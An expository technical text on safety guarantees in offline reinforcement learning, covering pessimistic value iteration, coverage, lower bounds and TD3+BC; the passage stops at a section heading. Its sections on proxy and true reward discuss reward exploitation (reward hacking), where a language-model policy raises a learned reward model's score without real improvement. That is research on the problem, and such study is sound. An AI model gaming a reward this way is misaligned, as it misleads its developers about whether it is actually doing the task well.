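# Safety guarantees of offline-trained policies under later online updates

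## Offline training, online updates and what a safety guarantee can mean

In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from a numerical score, called the reward, that rates what it does. In the offline form, the system learns only from a fixed set of past records. Theorists have proved limits on how badly a system trained this way can perform, provided that the training method penalizes whatever the records cover poorly. Those limits apply to the system as it is when offline training ends. In robotics and language modelling, developers often continue training the same system on experience it generates itself, and a common view is that starting with cautious training on past records makes this second stage safer.

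### A robot arm and a language model

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) taught seven robot arms to pick up objects. Their set-up illustrates three basic terms. The *state* is the information available at a given step: a colour image from a camera over the arm's shoulder, whether the gripper is open, and how high the gripper is. The *action* is a movement or rotation of the gripper, a command to open or close it, or a command to end the attempt. The *reward* is 1 if the attempt ends with an object held above a certain height and 0 otherwise, minus 0.05 for each step before the end. An attempt lasts at most 20 steps.

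A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Its *value* is the total reward it collects on average,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is more specific. It is the average total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a Q-function and built no separate policy. At each step their program samples 64 candidate actions, samples again around the best six, and settles on an action with a high estimate. The arm therefore behaves only as well as the estimates allow.

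For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three differences from standard reinforcement learning: prompts come from a dataset, so one response does not determine the next prompt; a single reward scores the full response; and the episode usually has one step, so discounting is not needed. Researchers call this a bandit problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes a finer view, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action and the state is the text so far.

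Language models bring in one more object, the *reference model*, a frozen copy from which training penalises departure. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give the usual objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response drawn from the policy and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution over responses lies from the reference model's. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty by the weakness of learned rewards: without it, the policy may drift away from its starting point and exploit errors in the reward model without getting any better.

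### Two stages of training

In *offline training*, the learning algorithm uses a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, without interacting with the environment. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the dataset is called the *behaviour policy*. An *online update* changes the policy using data it has just generated. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example where only the offline stage may be acceptable, because nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already have records of what physicians did.

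To improve on the behaviour policy, a policy learned from records alone must act differently from it, but the records do not show what those different actions would have led to. Levine and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a theorem about imitation. Suppose the dataset even gives the best action in every recorded state, and the learned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can put the policy in a state unlike any in the data, where the error rate $\epsilon$ no longer applies. If trainers also run the learned policy and label the states it reaches, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. For 20 steps and an error rate of one per cent, the bounds are 4 and 0.2 mistakes respectively, ignoring constants.

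Adding an online stage can bring large gains. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), the QT-Opt arm succeeded in 86% of grasps after learning from old data alone and in 96% after 28,000 more online grasps. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, pre-trained a general robot model offline on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then ran it on jobs such as folding laundry and retrained it on the results. On some of the hardest tasks, throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved. Their retraining applies an offline method to a growing store of data, so the offline and online stages are not always clearly separate. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) separates them more clearly, with supervised training first, then offline reinforcement learning on recorded robot attempts, then online learning with human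 corrections at difficult states.

Language models often go through a similar sequence. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented model, was trained on about a million pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and later by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward came from a *verifier*, a program or model that checks the answer.

### Bootstrapping and extrapolation error

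Many methods learn a Q-function by *bootstrapping*, which means estimating a value from other estimates. Q-learning, the method behind QT-Opt, moves its estimate for each recorded step towards a target,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The reward $r$ comes from the data. The second term is the algorithm's own current estimate for the best next action, and that action may appear nowhere in the data.

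*Extrapolation error* is the error in the estimated value of actions that the dataset covers poorly or not at all. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduces the term and attributes the error to a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions that the current policy would encounter. *Coverage* is how well the dataset represents those states and actions.

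A hypothetical example shows how the error spreads to earlier steps. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and suppose that rewards arrive only at the end. In some state, the arm can make a familiar grasp or a sideways lunge that is not in the dataset. The network correctly values the grasp at 0.5, but it values the lunge at 0.9 when the true value is 0.2. The target for an action that leads to this state uses the higher estimate, so it is 0.81 instead of 0.45. One step before that, the target is 0.73 instead of 0.41. Both targets are wrong even though the dataset covers those earlier actions well.

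Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the general pattern as a recursion. If $\zeta_k$ is the total error after $k$ rounds and $\delta_k$ the new error made in round $k$, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Each Bellman backup shrinks old errors by a factor of $\gamma$ and adds new ones. The new errors tend to be large where data are missing, since training never directly reduces them there. Extrapolation can overestimate or underestimate values, but taking a maximum favours the overestimates.

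Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the effect by training two agents to control a simulated hopping robot. Both used the same algorithm and learned from the same stream of records, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the records. The other did much worse in every trial. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert records of a simulated running robot. The algorithm's estimated values were huge, but the returns it earned were negative, and a larger dataset did not close the gap.

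*Pessimism* addresses the problem by lowering an estimated value by an amount that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. In the example above, deducting 0.6 from the value of the unrecorded lunge would lower it to 0.3. The maximum would then pick the familiar grasp, and the target one step earlier would be the correct 0.45. Online experience is another remedy. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that if a policy overrates an action and can still collect data, it will try the action and the result will correct the estimate, which does not happen with a fixed dataset.

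When a language model gives a single response and receives a single reward, there is no next state at the response level, and so no next-state value to bootstrap from. The equivalent danger arises when a learned reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained on.

### Four claims that share a name

Researchers use "guarantee" for at least four different claims about a trained policy $\hat\pi$, and none of them implies the others without further facts.

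A lower bound on value is a number $L$, computed from the data, such that $J(\hat\pi) \ge L$ with a stated probability. Even when the bound holds, it is useless if $L$ is very low. A bound on the shortfall limits how much lower the policy's value is than that of the best policy $\pi^*$, so that $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon$. A policy with a small shortfall can still perform badly if the best policy does too. Kumar and colleagues prove a shortfall bound in which $\varepsilon$ depends partly on how far the policies under consideration stray from the data.

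A third claim is that the new policy does no worse than some baseline, $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a restricted form of Q-learning matches or beats the behaviour policy, but only when each action has only one possible outcome and the policy starts from a state in the dataset. Amin and colleagues rely on a similar inequality for an idealised policy, which their neural network approximates.

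The fourth claim limits harmful events, which requires a separate measure of cost. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the standard form, in which the expected total cost must stay below a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows that, with a suitable choice of cost, the expected total equals the probability of entering an unsafe state, so the threshold caps that probability. Individual runs can still exceed the threshold, because it applies only to the average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter version, in which the total cost must stay within the threshold with probability 1.

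In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "with high probability" refers to the randomness of learning. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy that the algorithm selects keeps its *average* cost within the limit, but a single run of such a policy may still exceed it.

Suppose a warehouse arm earns a reward of 1 for each object it lifts, with no other rewards or penalties. The training data come from a human operator who succeeds in 60% of attempts, and the best possible policy would succeed in 95%. Three hypothetical policies would perform as follows.

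| Policy | Success rate | Breakages per 1,000 attempts | Value at least 0.5 | Within 0.1 of the best | No worse than the operator | At most 5 breakages per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast arm | 90% | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact copy of the operator | 60% | 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arm that never moves | 0% | 0 | No | No | No | Yes |

The fast arm meets every condition on reward but breaks four times as many objects as the limit allows. Subtracting reward for each breakage would make the fast arm score below the operator only if each deduction equaled the reward for nearly sixteen successful grasps.

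### True reward and proxy reward

The first three claims concern the number that $J$ averages, which may not be what the designer cares about. The *true reward* measures what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the signal used in training. Even the grasping arm learned from a proxy. Kalashnikov and colleagues had the arm drop each object and compared images to decide whether it had held anything. For language models, the proxy is often a second model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) deliberately separates the two rewards. Its proxy is the average score of three such reward models, and its true reward is the share of school mathematics problems that the policy answers correctly, which is measured but never used in training.

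When the proxy rises while the true reward stalls or falls, the policy is engaged in *reward exploitation*, also known as reward hacking. For a one-step problem, simple algebra links the two rewards:

$$J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) \ge J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|r_{\mathrm{proxy}} - r_{\mathrm{true}}\big|.$$

The last term is the average gap between the proxy and true rewards on the responses that $\pi$ produces. If a policy scores 0.80 on the proxy and the gap is 0.05, its true value is at least 0.75. Once an update changes the responses, the old figure of 0.05 no longer applies, even if the proxy score has gone up. The gap also limits the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues describe, because trying an overrated action corrects the estimate only if the reward it returns is correct.

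### The argument for a conservative start

The case for starting conservatively has three premises:

1. Pessimistic training keeps poorly covered actions from inflating the policy's estimated value.
2. The resulting bound remains informative after online updates have changed the policy.
3. A policy that starts near its data stays where the reward signal is accurate.

Therefore, a more conservative start makes later updates safer.

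Sahoo and colleagues describe the core of this reasoning as an "implicit contract" behind the usual way of training language models. A more conservative model is supposed to start the online phase closer to the reward model's training data, and therefore exploit the reward model less. They call this the conventional wisdom and attribute it to offline theory, but don't cite a theorem for it. They report the opposite result in their own experiment.

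Proving the first premise requires showing that the deduction for uncertainty is at least as large as the error. The second premise is less secure, because a bound on $J(\hat\pi)$ applies only to $\hat\pi$, and an online update produces a different policy. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper, argues on related grounds that pessimistic training aims for a policy ready for immediate use, and that this aim is incomplete if the policy will keep learning.

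The third premise assumes that a policy that starts close to its training data will stay close to it, although online updates are meant to change the policy. It also assumes that the records used to train the policy and the comparisons used to train the reward model cover the same kinds of responses. They may not, so a policy can stay close to its own training data and still produce responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

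The words "conservative" and "safer" change meaning between the premises and the conclusion. In the first premise, being conservative means lowering uncertain value estimates, while in the third it means staying close to a dataset or a reference model, and a method can do either without the other. The first two premises concern a lower bound on value, but someone worried about the safety of later updates usually wants to know whether the policy will exploit its reward or cause more accidents. A lower bound on proxy value is not enough to determine either.

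## How pessimism bounds extrapolation error

The argument for a conservative start begins with the claim that pessimistic training keeps poorly covered actions from inflating a policy's estimated value. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved a version of this claim in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Their theorem limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, without assuming that the data cover every state and action. The proof also gives a lower bound on the policy's true value.

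### Three sources of lost value

Jin and colleagues study tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and no discounting. From the data, an algorithm builds an estimated Q-function $\hat Q_h$ for each step $h$, a policy $\hat\pi$ and an estimated value $\hat V_h$. If the algorithm knew the environment's real probabilities, it could compute the correct one-step target for its own next-step estimate:

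$$(\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h = s, a_h = a\big].$$

The error at step $h$ is $\iota_h = \mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1} - \hat Q_h$. It is positive where the estimate is too low and negative where it is too high. The shortfall from a given starting state then splits exactly into three sums:

$$V_1^{\pi^*} - V_1^{\hat\pi} = \underbrace{-\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*_h) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi_h)\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

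Here $\hat Q_h(s,\pi_h)$ is the average estimate over the actions $\pi$ takes in state $s$. Spurious correlation is the overestimation along the learned policy's path, and intrinsic uncertainty is the underestimation along the best policy's path. Optimisation error is the estimated value of the best policy's actions minus that of the learned policy's actions. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, so its optimisation error is never positive.

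Greedy choice is a problem, however, because the policy and the errors come from the same data. The best policy $\pi^*$ depends only on the environment, so chance errors in the dataset do not affect its actions. The learned policy favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. In a one-step problem with unbiased estimates, the spurious correlation would average zero if the policy were independent of the errors, but it can be large under greedy choice.

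### A bandit with eleven arms

Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bandit whose rewards have Gaussian noise of variance 1. Such a bandit might have eleven actions, or arms. One arm has a true mean of 0.5 and 400 samples in the dataset. The other ten each have a true mean of 0 and one sample.

An average of $N$ samples has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.05 for the good arm and 1 for each of the others. Greedy choice picks the good arm only if all ten single readings fall below its average of roughly 0.5. Each reading does so with probability 0.69, and all ten do so with probability about 0.025, so greedy choice picks a worthless arm about 97% of the time. The estimate for the chosen arm averages about 1.54, although the arm's true mean is nearly always 0.

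A pessimistic learner subtracts $3/\sqrt N$ from each estimate before choosing. This lowers the good arm's estimate by 0.15 and each of the others by 3. A worthless arm can then be chosen only if its single reading is above about 3.35, and the chance that any of the ten has such a reading is about 0.4%.

The decomposition shows what the penalty changes. Suppose that in one dataset the good arm averages 0.48 and the luckiest worthless arm reads 1.80.

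| Rule | Arm chosen | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimisation error | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | Worthless | 1.80 | 0.02 | −1.32 | 0.50 |
| Highest estimate after penalty | Good | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes the estimate for the good arm less accurate, lowering it from 0.48 to 0.33 when the true value is 0.5. But it stops the rule from choosing an arm because of one lucky reading.

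Greedy choice can fail even when most of the data comes from the best arm. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more samples, there is a bandit in which each sample has at least a 91% chance of coming from the best arm, yet greedy choice loses almost 0.3 on average. They explain that an arm with very few samples can look best by chance.

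### Pessimistic value iteration

With several steps, an overestimate at one step enters the targets for earlier steps, so the penalty has to apply at every step. The penalty also has to be large enough. Jin and colleagues make this requirement precise with the *uncertainty quantifier*. Let $\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1}$ be the algorithm's estimate of the one-step target. A function $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ is a $\xi$-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the collection of the data,

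$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - (\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and } h \text{ at once}.$$

The inequality must hold even for actions that never appear in the data, which is possible because rewards are bounded. With $H-h+1$ steps left, every correct target lies between 0 and $H-h+1$, so a penalty of $H-h+1$ always suffices if the estimate also lies in that range.

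Pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last step:

1. Set the estimated value after step $H$ to zero.
2. At step $h$, use the data to estimate the target $\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1}$ and compute $\Gamma_h$ for every state and action.
3. Subtract $\Gamma_h$ from the estimated target.
4. Raise any negative result to 0 and lower any result above $H-h+1$ to that limit. This gives $\hat Q_h$.
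5. In each state, let $\hat\pi_h$ take the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and let $\hat V_h$ be that highest value.
6. Move to step $h-1$ and repeat from step 2, until the first step of the task is done.

Jin and colleagues subtract $\Gamma_h$ from their estimates, whereas algorithms that explore online often add a similar term so that the policy tries unfamiliar actions.

### The bound on the shortfall

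If $\Gamma_h$ is a $\xi$-uncertainty quantifier, then with probability at least $1-\xi$ the learned policy satisfies

$$V_1^{\pi^*} - V_1^{\hat\pi} \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\Big].$$

The proof starts from a dataset on which the quantifier's inequality holds, so the estimated target is within $\Gamma_h$ of the correct one. After the algorithm subtracts $\Gamma_h$, the estimate is between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$ below the correct target. Truncation preserves both limits because the correct target lies between 0 and $H-h+1$. Therefore $0 \le \iota_h \le 2\Gamma_h$ everywhere.

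Since no error is negative, the spurious correlation is at most zero. The optimisation error is also at most zero because the policy is greedy with respect to $\hat Q_h$. Only the intrinsic uncertainty can be positive, and it is at most the sum of $2\Gamma_h$ along the best policy's path.

In the bandit, the bound is twice the good arm's penalty of 0.15, or 0.30. (The example leaves out truncation because Gaussian rewards can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and a one-step argument doesn't need it.) The only possible shortfalls are 0 and 0.5, so a bound of 0.30 rules out the worthless arms. The bound applies when all eleven estimates are within three standard deviations of the truth, which happens about 97% of the time. The policy fails only 0.4% of the time, much less than the other 3%, because many large errors do no harm, such as a estimate for a worthless arm that is far too low.

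Penalties add up over a long task. If the best policy for a 20-step grasp incurs a penalty of only 0.02 at each step, the bound is 0.8, which is too loose to be very useful when an attempt earns at most 1.

### A lower bound on the learned policy's value

Jin and colleagues point out that the pessimistic Q-function lies below the best policy's Q-function. That alone would not show that the estimate is safe to rely on, because the learned policy could be much worse than the best one. Their proof contains a stronger result, however. One of its intermediate identities is

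$$\hat V_1 - V_1^{\hat\pi} = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h].$$

The errors are non-negative whenever the quantifier holds, so the right-hand side is at most zero, and the learned policy is worth at least as much as the algorithm estimates. Rashidinejad and colleagues state the corresponding inequality directly for their own version of pessimistic value iteration. Combining the identity with the bound on intrinsic uncertainty gives a chain:

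$$V_1^{\pi^*} - 2\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h] \;\le\; \hat V_1 \;\le\; V_1^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; V_1^{\pi^*}.$$

For the bandit, this places the pessimistic estimate between 0.20 and 0.50.

The algorithm outputs $\hat V_1$, so anyone who trusts the quantifier has a lower bound on value as soon as training ends. The shortfall bound usually can't be calculated for a particular dataset, because it is an average over the states and actions of the best policy, and nobody knows that policy in advance. It still explains when pessimism works well.

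### Linear features and the rate of improvement

To apply the theorem, someone has to construct a valid $\Gamma_h$. Jin and colleagues do so for *linear* environments, in which a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, determines both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state through linear formulas. The algorithm estimates each target by ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the coefficients slightly. For a dataset of $K$ recorded attempts, indexed by $\tau$, it computes

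$$\Lambda_h = \sum_{\tau=1}^{K} \phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top + I, \qquad \Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ measures how much data lies in each direction of feature space, and the penalty is large for actions whose features point in directions with little data. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$, where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair appears at step $h$. This is almost the penalty in the bandit example, with $\beta = 3$.

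Jin and colleagues prove that this penalty is a valid quantifier when $\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)}$ for a suitable constant $c$. If the data cover the best policy's path well enough, the shortfall is then at most of order

$$d^{3/2} H^2 K^{-1/2},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Four times as many attempts halve the bound. Doubling the number of steps requires about sixteen times as much data for the same bound, and doubling the number of features requires about eight times as much. The proof leaves the constants unspecified, so it gives a rate of improvement and no figure that an engineer could use directly.

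$\beta$ is large partly because the algorithm reuses data. It computes the estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the same attempts it then uses at step $h$, so the proof must cover every value function it could have produced. Jin and colleagues show that using a separate portion of the data at each step reduces $\beta$ from order $dH$ to order $\sqrt d\,H$, ignoring logarithms. Each step then has only $1/H$ of the data, so splitting helps mainly when there are fewer steps than features.

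### Why covering one good policy is enough

The shortfall bound includes only the penalties along the best policy's path. Poor coverage elsewhere makes other actions look worse than they are, which is harmless if those actions are inferior. A million more samples of the worthless arms would leave the bandit's bound at 0.30.

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a ratio called *concentrability*. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that a record in the dataset has that state and action. The coverage ratio of $\pi$ is the smallest $C^\pi$ such that

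$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the data match the policy's own behaviour. The ratio is infinite if the policy takes an action that the data could never contain. Older analyses often required a finite limit on the ratio for *every* policy. In the bandit, using shares of the 410 samples for $\mu$, the ratio is 1.025 for the policy that always plays the good arm and 410 for a policy that always plays one of the others. Only the 1.025 matters for pessimistic choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of pessimistic choice is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*\log(2N|\mathcal{A}|)/N}$, where $C^*$ is the best policy's ratio, $N$ is the number of samples and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms.

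Rashidinejad and colleagues show that pessimistic choice performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, so the comparison policy need not be the best one. This matters when the best action is rare in the data. If one of the single-sample arms in the bandit actually had a mean of 0.9, the penalty would usually prevent the algorithm from finding it, and the bound against that arm would be 6, which is too large to be useful. The learned policy's guarantee relative to the well-sampled arm would still hold.

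The learned policy does not have to resemble the behaviour policy. Suppose there are two arms, a worthless one with 10,000 samples and a good one with 400, so the behaviour policy played the good arm about 4% of the time. A pessimistic algorithm will almost always select the policy that plays the good arm every time. That policy's KL divergence from the data is about 3.3 nats, but the shortfall bound is still 0.30.

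Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reach similar conclusions without a penalty for each action. For every candidate policy $\pi$, their algorithm keeps a set $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ of value functions that approximately satisfy the one-step equations on the data. It then chooses the policy whose lowest possible starting value is highest:

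$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\pi} f(s_0,\pi).$$

If the true Q-function of each policy belongs to its set, the guarantee follows in two short steps. The value of the learned policy is at least the minimum over its own set, and by the way the algorithm chose it, that minimum is at least as high as the minimum for any other policy $\pi$. The value of $\pi$ is at most the maximum over $\mathcal{F}_\pi$. Hence

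$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\pi} f(s_0,\pi) - \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\pi} f(s_0,\pi).$$

The gap on the right is small if the data determine the value of $\pi$ well. The data need not cover every action $\pi$ takes, as long as the remaining value functions agree on the values of the missing actions.

The data always cover the behaviour policy, with a ratio of 1. Xie and colleagues use this to prove that the learned policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ records, plus a term for how badly the value functions fit. The guarantee of doing no worse than a baseline therefore holds only approximately, and with few records the learned policy may still be noticeably worse.

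Xie and colleagues' method is not practical as stated, because it would have to evaluate every candidate policy separately. They also give a version that improves one policy in repeated small steps, but its general bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/5}$, where $n$ is the amount of data. Halving that bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the first method.

Another option is to learn a model of the environment. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, keep the transition models consistent with the data and score each policy by its lowest expected return under any of them. If the true model is among the candidates, the learned policy performs comparably to any policy that the data cover, including policies that base their actions on the full history of an episode.

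### What no method can avoid

Pessimism removes the loss from spurious correlation but not the loss from intrinsic uncertainty. To show that some loss from intrinsic uncertainty is unavoidable, Jin and colleagues construct two environments that produce nearly identical data. In both, the first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to a state that gives no reward. The environments differ only in which of two actions is more likely to reach the rewarding state.

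Suppose the better action succeeds with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.50, and the dataset contains 100 trials of each. The worse action will have the better record about a quarter of the time. No rule can have a lower error rate in both possible environments, since a rule that favours one action does worse when the other is better. With 20 rewarded steps remaining, each wrong choice lowers expected reward by 1 unit.

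Jin and colleagues use this construction to derive a lower bound that holds for any algorithm. In the worst linear environment, the algorithm's expected shortfall relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path is at least a fixed constant. The upper bound for pessimistic value iteration has the same form, multiplied by $\beta$. Pessimism is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

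Rashidinejad and colleagues express the limit in terms of coverage. For a problem with $S$ states and discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 0.5, no method can guarantee an expected shortfall below the order of

$$\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2 N} + \sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3 N}},$$

capped at the largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The first term remains even when an expert supplied all the data, because the dataset may by chance contain no example of the right action in some state. The second grows as the data move away from the best policy. The sample size that their pessimistic method needs exceeds what this limit implies by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ over most of the range of $C^*$. When $\gamma$ is 0.95, that factor is 400.

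These lower bounds don't prove that pessimism is always best. When the best arm of a bandit supplies more than half of the data on average, the error from choosing the arm with the most samples falls exponentially with $N$. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their penalty can match this rate and also remain optimal when the best arm is rare. Copying the most common action loses this advantage once there are two or more states, because that action may be wrong in some of them, and more data will not correct it. In that setting, pessimistic choice is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every value of $C^*$.

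### The conditions behind the guarantees

The general theorem holds even without good coverage. If the data barely cover the best policy, the penalties are large and the bound is correct but uninformative. Other conditions affect whether the bound holds at all.

The data must come from the environment in which the policy will act. Jin and colleagues call this requirement *compliance*. Given a state and an action, the recorded reward and next state must follow the environment's own probabilities. How the data collector chose actions hardly matters. It could have changed its behaviour between attempts, or even run an online learning algorithm. But if a warehouse replaces its gripper after collecting the data, the theorem gives no guarantee for the new gripper, because the old records describe a different environment.

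The compliance assumption also covers rewards. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 0.6 to every reward from one of the bandit's worthless arms, and both this arm and the good one have 400 samples. After the penalty, the worthless arm's estimate is around 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the good arm, and pessimistic selection picks it about 92% of the time. The supposed lower bound of 0.45 is far above the arm's true mean of 0. With 40,000 samples of each arm, the penalty falls to 0.015, the wrong choice becomes practically certain, and the supposed bound rises to about 0.585. The theorem still holds for the recorded reward, but it does not protect against a gap between the proxy and true rewards, because the penalty depends on the number of readings and not on their accuracy. Uehara and Sun avoid the issue by assuming, for simplicity, that the reward function is known.

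The quantifier must also be valid for all states and actions at once. In the bandit, $3/\sqrt N$ works because there are few arms and the noise level is known. If the noise's standard deviation doubled, all eleven errors would stay within their penalties only about 21% of the time. With the original noise but 1,000 single-sample arms instead of ten, a worthless arm would be chosen about a third of the time. For this reason, the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use for bandits grows with the logarithm of the number of arms. Linear models have a formula for a valid penalty, but Xie and colleagues say a reliable measure of uncertainty is very hard to obtain for general function classes, which include neural networks.

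Finally, the functions that the algorithm can represent must suit the problem. In the linear case, the features must determine rewards and transitions. Xie and colleagues require only that the function class contain a good approximation to the Q-function of every candidate policy (*realizability*) and that a one-step update of any function in the class stay close to the class (*completeness*). Uehara and Sun note that enlarging a class can destroy completeness, so a more flexible model is not necessarily safer. They avoid assuming completeness by assuming instead that the true transition model is among the candidates, which is usually a stronger assumption than realizability for value functions. If the class fits imperfectly, Xie and colleagues' bound includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared misfit. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$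 and $\gamma = 0.95$, this term is 0.2 before constants, and more data will not reduce it.

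## Pessimistic algorithms with neural networks, and what they leave unproved

The linear penalty of Jin and colleagues requires a known list of features. A robot that works from joint sensors or camera images has no such list, so engineers estimate the values of its actions with neural networks. Practical algorithms replace the uncertainty quantifier with something a network can compute. Some keep the policy near the recorded actions, and some subtract a penalty wherever the predictions of several learned models differ. Others lower the estimated values of unrecorded actions or never use those values.

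### Staying close to recorded actions

TD3 is an online algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. It trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates in its targets, which reduces overestimation. A separate policy network outputs one action, $\pi(s)$, and learns to raise the estimated value. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted TD3 to fixed datasets by rescaling the state features and adding one term to the policy's objective:

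$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big].$$

The new term penalises the squared distance from the recorded action $a$. The result is TD3+BC, where BC stands for *behaviour cloning*, or plain imitation.

Suppose the recorded action in some state is always 0, and the Q-network's estimate rises by 0.4 for each unit of action. The objective is then highest at $\pi(s) = 0.2\lambda$. If the slope is an extrapolation error, the penalty limits how far the policy follows it, but the wrong estimate stays in the network. Multiplying every reward by ten would have the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten, so TD3+BC divides the Q-values by their average size in each training batch, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains.

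An action can be close to the data on average without resembling any recorded action. If half the records steer left around an obstacle ($a=-1$) and half steer right ($a=1$), the squared penalty is smallest at $a=0$, which steers straight into the obstacle.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

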